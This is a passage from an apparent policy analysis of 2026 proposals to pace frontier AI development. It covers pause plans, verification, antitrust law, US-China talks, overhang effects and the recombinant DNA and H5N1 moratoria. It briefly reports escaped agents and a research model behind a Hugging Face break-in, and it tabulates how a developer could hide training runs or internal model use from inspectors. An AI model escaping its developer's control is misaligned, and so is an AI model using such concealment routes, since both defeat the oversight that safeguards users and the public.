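OpenAI came close to the first two steps in August 2026, when it paused some of its work on Astra. Alaga and Schuett's plan would then have required Anthropic and Google to check whether they had similar models and pause those too, but neither company was obliged to follow it.

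### The proposals of 2026

In September, Amodei proposed that frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says he suggested they could limit the computing power used for training, the kind of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. The law firm adds that an agreement could set checkpoints so that, for example, a model with a certain hacking ability would need particular safety certificates before further development.

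In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued that laws take time, so companies should start setting standards voluntarily, with embedded evaluators checking that they comply. He wanted these standards alongside legislation.

Altman and Musk responded the same day. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither fully endorsed the plan. Altman backed pacing and promised to admit evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed a variation of the plan within hours.

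Hassabis favours a standards body for the industry. Such a body can write common rules and check models against them, but it can hold back a model only if developers have agreed to obey it or the law requires them to. The nearest equivalent so far is a promise by the six signatories of the White House Accord, including Google, to meet regularly to set standards, but they have not agreed that these meetings can hold back anyone's model.

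Amodei's November plan relies on law instead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists the plan's parts: risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, a waiting period, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. During the 60-to-90-day waiting period, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to help build its successor. Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own 14-day rule is a shorter trial of this waiting period.

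The waiting period would need a precise trigger. Suppose it applied to any model at least 5 ECI points better than the developer's previous one. A developer could then train three models in a row, each 4 points better than the last, and gain 12 points without waiting. Comparing each model with the last one that had gone through a waiting period would prevent this, because the second model would already be 8 points better and would trigger the wait.

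The US government has already shown it can hold back a release. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks that summer, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Amodei's plan would go further by restricting what companies do with their models internally.

Critics object from both directions. In August, Sacks argued that making models wait for testing and approval would "handicap the U.S. relative to China" (Fortune, 2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders don't think slowing down is enough, so they have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

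Hours after Amodei published his plan, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman. It proposes limits on how much smarter than people AI can become. Developers could relax these limits as safety techniques improve. It also proposes a series of capability thresholds, each of which a developer could pass only by showing that its safeguards were good enough. Log-perplexity and other tests would indicate when a model had reached a threshold. At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they could still monitor the model.

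News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the plan builds on Pachocki's essay of 22 November, which also called for developers to agree in advance on the monitoring improvements each threshold would require. OpenAI does not specify how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would play. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, Altman called the plan a "high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

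| Plan | What it limits | Who measures | Who enforces | Have rivals agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Training compute, training runs or AI research by AI | Embedded evaluators | The companies at first | To the aim, but not to any particular limit |
| Amodei, November | Unsafe models, and use of a much stronger model to build its successor | Independent testers and embedded evaluators | The government | OpenAI proposed its own plan instead |
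| OpenAI, November | How far AI surpasses people, and progress past each threshold without safeguards | Not settled | Not settled | Not when OpenAI published it |

Log-perplexity would be a poor limit by itself. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, so a limit at that level would have allowed almost three years of progress. Human performance isn't a useful threshold either, because researchers at Redwood found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted text better than people did. Developers would therefore have to rely heavily on the other tests, many of which are already becoming too easy for models.

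### What the others would have to check

Felstead reports that Anthropic would consider a pause credible only if several well-resourced developers in more than one country stopped under the same conditions and each verified that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. The employees who signed the July letter thought the tools for this did not yet exist.

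How hard a limit is to check depends on what it covers.

| What outsiders check | Best evidence | How a developer could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| A large training run | Numbers of chips, electricity use and records of computing jobs | Split the run between sites or record it as other work |
| Internal use of a new model | Logs of which jobs used the model, and for what | Run a copy on a few chips outside the logs |
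| Better algorithms | Research notes, small experiments and unexplained gains | Leave the idea out of the records and test it on few chips |

A large pretraining run is the easiest kind of training to detect, because it occupies so many chips for weeks. Outsiders can see that a data centre exists and estimate how much power it uses, but they would need internal records to tell what the chips are doing. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise, because much of it involves a model attempting tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers.

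Using a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. A developer that had promised to wait 90 days could run a copy for its researchers on a small part of its computing power, and nobody outside would notice. Inspectors would need to see the logs, know that they were complete, and judge whether each job was safety research or capability research.

Algorithmic progress is the hardest to check because it may consist of an idea that one researcher explains to another. It also weakens limits on computing power. In an example from Anthropic's safety framework, better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer under a fixed limit could, after one year, train a model that would originally have required three times the limit. The limit would have to fall by two-thirds every year to cancel this out.

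Rivals won't want to show each other their records, so a third party that both trust has to inspect them. An embedded evaluator could confirm to OpenAI that Anthropic had started no large training run, and disclose nothing else about Anthropic's research. But OpenAI would want the same assurance about its other competitors, and Anthropic would want it about OpenAI. OpenAI has no permanent team of evaluators yet. METR's team at Anthropic can't see the models' architecture, so it could miss some of the algorithmic progress that an agreement was meant to limit.

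### Competition law

Rivals that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Some, such as price fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal *per se*, meaning a court won't consider the companies' reasons. Felstead argues that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output.

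A safety motive might not help even under the rule of reason. An engineers' association banned its members from competing on price and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public.

The features that make a pause work also make it easier to prosecute. If two developers sign a promise to pause, tell each other about failed tests, inspect each other's records and punish cheating, they create good evidence of an illegal agreement. Without these measures, neither can be confident that the other has stopped.

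Some lawyers are more optimistic. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*. Felstead accepts that a court might treat the risk of catastrophe differently from ordinary safety claims. But a developer would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and could owe three times the damages if it lost.

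Legal risk also depends on how an agreement is written. Holland & Knight contrasts a joint promise to slow capability development with a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own schedule. The second is much safer legally but would not necessarily delay development. Common safety standards carry their own risk if companies treat them as a maximum. Clubic reports that carmakers in Europe paid about $1 billion in fines after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

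AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who used the phrase "moat-digging", suspects companies that want both regulation and an exemption of trying to keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

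Officials have been more open to narrower cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who was then running the antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats. It doesn't settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development. The Biden administration withdrew the more general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* noted in mid-2026 that the government had not replaced them. New guidelines would help, but they would not stop states or private parties from suing.

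Companies already cooperate in ways that don't limit their pace. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*. In April 2026, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* mentioned reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were cooperating against Chinese companies copying their models. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division at the time would not say whether this cooperation was legal.

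The first lawsuit came within ten days of Amodei's September essay. According to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), it claims that the four companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which may have harmed paying subscribers. Companies can publicly support the same idea without agreeing to act on it, and Google released four Gemini 4 models that autumn, which makes a joint slowdown look unlikely. But the suit shows that developers can face legal costs merely for appearing to coordinate.

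A law that limits every developer avoids most of this problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with one another. This gives Amodei's legal waiting period an important advantage over a private agreement with the same terms. Felstead wrote in June that legislation was the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### The United States and China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei wants democratic governments to seek an agreement with China as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify.

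The US and Chinese governments have begun talks on AI, but not on limiting its development. After Trump hosted China's president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed. The two governments also agreed to a dialogue, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Neither government announced any limit on training or using models.

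A hotline could still make limits easier to agree on later. If one government warns the other about escaped agents and the warning proves accurate, each learns something about whether it can trust the other. The players in the second game lack that kind of trust. But a government can report accidents honestly and still conceal a training run, so the hotline can't replace inspections.

Some Chinese observers doubt American motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, days before it called on developers in June to slow down.

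China also has less to gain from an equal slowdown. If American developers are seven months ahead and both countries stop for a year, the Americans will still be seven months ahead at the end. The Chinese government would be accepting second place for that year in return for less danger, and would probably want something else as well. Access to advanced chips is an obvious thing to offer, but Amodei wants to restrict it further. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills aimed at China, including the Chip Security bill. Tighter controls could lengthen the American lead, giving American developers more time to slow down safely, but they would also remove one of the main things the United States could offer China in return for slowing down.

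## Whether delay changes direction or only timing

Sceptics argue that voluntary restraint delays dangerous AI but changes little else. They say that the delays are short, that companies keep pursuing the same goal with the same methods, and that chips, data and ideas accumulate in the meantime.

Among critics, Tech Trenches stresses how little Anthropic loses by postponing the pretraining run, while Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and leads others to race as well. Even Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody had a good answer for how developers would use the extra time. Researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that period, which he compares to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes this has changed with today's models.

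### Short delays and an unchanged goal

The delays have been short. Amodei says an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's six-week postponement is about a ninth of the lower figure, and OpenAI's two pauses in RL add up to less than that.

Six weeks can still be useful if the company spends them on safety. In Gan's scenario, moving all capability research compute to safety research for six weeks would cut the monthly risk at every later capability level by about 23 percent, compared with about 11 percent if safety research continued at its usual level. But to keep the final model's risk of catastrophe below about 5 percent a month, safety research would have to reduce the danger by a factor of 57. That would take more than 17 months even if all compute went to safety. These figures depend on a guess about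 how productive safety research is.

The sceptics are also right that the goal is the same. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress," and he expects progress will still seem fast.

It is less clear that the methods are the same. OpenAI stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training after its September pause. According to Mathur, Anthropic now assesses whether major algorithmic advances are safe and easy to monitor before it uses them in training. If Anthropic rejected an efficient algorithm because it made a model's reasoning harder to follow, the resulting model would be different as well as later. Anthropic has not publicly named an algorithm it rejected for this reason.

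### Catch-up after a pause

The claim that a pause leads to faster progress afterwards relies on the idea of an overhang. AI Impacts uses this word for situations where leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more compute for training. A pause can create an overhang because more chips become available while developers hold back from larger training runs.

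How much of the lost time a developer recovers after halting research depends on what else stops. In a made-up example, a developer's research would normally produce 1 unit of progress in the first year, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and 8 in the fourth, because its stock of chips keeps growing. The developer halts research for the whole first year. The table shows how late it reaches each level of progress it would otherwise have reached at the end of a year.

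| What happens during the halt | Level due after year 1 | Level due after year 2 | Level due after year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and chip growth both stop | 12 months late | 12 months late | 12 months late |
| Research stops, but chips keep arriving | 6 months late | 3 months late | 1.5 months late |
| Only the largest training runs stop, and smaller ones yield the same ideas | Late until the first large run finishes | On time | On time |

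When research stops but chips keep arriving, the developer permanently loses 1 unit of progress, but the resulting delay shrinks as its stock of chips grows, because each unit then takes less time to produce. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month halt at the start delays the next small improvement by 12 months but the end point by about 5.2 months.

AI Impacts thinks development would partly catch up after a delay, but doesn't know by how much. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for similar cases in other technologies and found none, so history offers little support for a sudden jump. One reader replied that most technologies are limited by progress in research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper whether or not developers pause.

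*Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that a pause would cause a sharp jump only if it held back a single input while everything else continued at the same speed. A broad pause would hold back several inputs, such as the number of people entering the field. A commenter on the post expected a narrower pause that capped only the largest training runs, and estimated that after three years the same money would buy 64 times as much compute. That estimate assumes a fourfold improvement every year, but the two graphics cards the commenter cites as evidence came out about two years apart. A fourfold improvement every two years would give a factor of only 8 over three years.

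Anthropic's postponement resembles the narrow pause because its smaller experiments continued and its chips kept arriving. Some catch-up is therefore likely, but the overhang should be small. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, Anthropic would have about 17 percent more compute after six weeks.

Slower growth in compute could have a more lasting effect than a halt. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) observe that compute and METR's time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. Under OpenAI's spending forecast, growth in compute slows from about 2028. Models that complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

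This challenges the view that ideas accumulate regardless of what companies do. If a halt stopped experiments, it would stop many new ideas too. But the evidence is limited, as Whitfill and colleagues tested their model on only two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and don't consider the result decisive. They also assume that compute, not labour, limits research. That may already be wrong, since METR attributes much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI.

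If AI development speeds up after a pause and catches up to where it would have been, safety researchers have less time to study each new model and society has less time to adapt to it. AI Impacts therefore suggests that if catch-up were certain, it might be better not to pause now.

In Gan's model, however, faster progress after a pause can reduce the danger, because the developer spends less time with each dangerous model. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, but a pause that starts after about month 13 raises it. These results assume that the danger of moving to a stronger model does not depend on how fast the developer gets there. If rushing makes the move more dangerous, even an early pause could do harm.

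A long joint pause also becomes harder to sustain as compute accumulates. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted. After both have paused for two years, it needs less than six months because it has more chips. Each side therefore has less time to respond if the other secretly resumes. In the paper's example, an agreement remains worth keeping for about 19 months, or about 25 if both sides carry out safety research that the other can verify.

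### When timing decides the outcome

A delay can change the outcome without changing how anyone builds AI, because people are developing defences at the same time. If a dangerous capability is due in 8 months and its safeguard in 10, the world will be unprotected for two months. Delaying the capability by one month would halve that period, and delaying it by three would let the safeguard arrive first. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to defenders before the public.

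The result changes if the halt also delays the safeguard. The next table shows how long the halt must last for the safeguard to arrive first, assuming each month of halt delays the capability by a full month.

| Effect of each month of halt on the safeguard | Halt needed |
|---|---|
| It arrives a third of a month earlier, because halted staff help to build it | More than 1.5 months |
| None | More than 2 months |
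| It arrives half a month later | More than 4 months |
| It arrives a full month later | No halt is long enough |

A halt is likely to delay a safeguard if the same engineers build both the model and its protections, or if safety researchers need the halted model for their tests. OpenAI locked away the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, which made another escape less likely but also made it harder to find out why the model had behaved as it did.

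A postponed training run should do less harm to safety research, because researchers keep the models they already have. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong. If he is right, researchers have plenty to study before the next model exists. Some safeguards may still need testing on the stronger model, since a monitor that works on one model may miss what the next one does.

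The three-month delay in the example must also delay the whole frontier. It doesn't help if a rival reaches the capability in month 8, or if catch-up reduces the delay to less than two months. In practice, nobody knows when the capability or the safeguard will arrive. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports Pachocki's warning that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, leaving safety oversight behind. The capability would then arrive sooner than expected, but the safeguard might not, so a delay that once looked long enough could be too short.

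### Three ways to change direction

A company that delays can also change what it builds. It can move resources to safety work, refuse to develop AI beyond a certain capability without a safeguard, or adopt a practice that later becomes law.

There is good evidence that resources have moved toward safety, at least for now. Anthropic is transferring more than 100 employees to safety work, and OpenAI has set aside compute for continuous attacks on its own defences. Whether this changes the direction of development depends on whether the shift outlasts the delays. If the transferred employees return to capability research once pretraining starts, Anthropic will have gained some safety research but will divide its effort much as before.

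Making a capability conditional on a safeguard has the clearest record of changing both the direction and the timing of development. OpenAI blocked some work on Astra until it met stricter security standards, then released the model with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted, so customers received a different product as well as a later one.

Pachocki wants to apply the same principle to the whole industry. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once the company moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. The company expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki did not propose a number or a date, but a limit of 0.72, for example, would keep developers from reaching that range until researchers had something better than chain-of-thought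 monitoring.

Acts such as California's SB 53 have already written a weak form of company practices into law, but no American law yet imposes a waiting period like the one Amodei proposes. The Straits Times reports that the Democrats' large gains in the November midterm elections could bring more scrutiny of AI companies. The best evidence so far that a voluntary pause can lead to lasting rules comes from biology.

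### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974, a committee of eleven scientists led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into a form that could multiply inside bacteria. Berg later recalled that scientists observed the moratorium universally.

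About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with the principle that riskier experiments required stronger containment. Some experiments would require bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. No suitable strain existed, and the microbiologist Roy Curtiss and his colleagues took more than a year to produce one. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

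The H5N1 pause began on 20 January 2012. Laboratories led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had altered bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, but journals published both laboratories' results during that time, so other scientists could still learn the methods.

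| | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 influenza |
|---|---|---|
| Who stopped | Molecular biologists worldwide, at the request of 11 scientists | 39 leading flu researchers |
| How long | About 7 months, and longer for the riskiest experiments | About 12 months |
| What rules followed | NIH guidelines that matched containment to risk | US reviews of risky experiments before the government funded them |
| Did the research resume? | Yes, from 1975, and the NIH relaxed its rules from 1978 | Yes, from 2013, but the US government stopped funding similar work from 2014 to 2017 |

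Neither pause ended the research, but the recombinant DNA moratorium changed how scientists did it. The guidelines that followed affected the race to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1978 a Harvard team took its experiment to a high-security military laboratory in England to meet the containment rules. The start-up Genentech made the insulin first, using synthetic genes, which faced fewer restrictions.

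The H5N1 pause fits the sceptics' argument better. The same laboratories later resumed similar work, although with more government review. Governments might have introduced some of these rules without either pause, since both fields were already attracting public concern.

AI companies would find it much harder to copy these pauses. Berg and his colleagues could reach most of the relevant laboratories with a letter in a scientific journal. The biologists also published their work, so anyone who broke the moratorium would have had trouble taking credit for the results. AI developers keep their methods secret and can profit from a model without explaining how they trained it.

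The biologists gave up less, too. They postponed particular experiments and could work on something else in the meantime, while a frontier developer that stops training risks losing billions of dollars in sales. A public funder such as the NIH could also withhold grants from laboratories that ignored its rules. Suppliers of computing power could similarly cut off some AI developers, but they earn more when those developers train more.

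Biology faced a version of this problem once companies entered the field. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, though many promised to follow them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already closed this gap locally in 1977 with a law applying the guidelines to everyone, including private companies.
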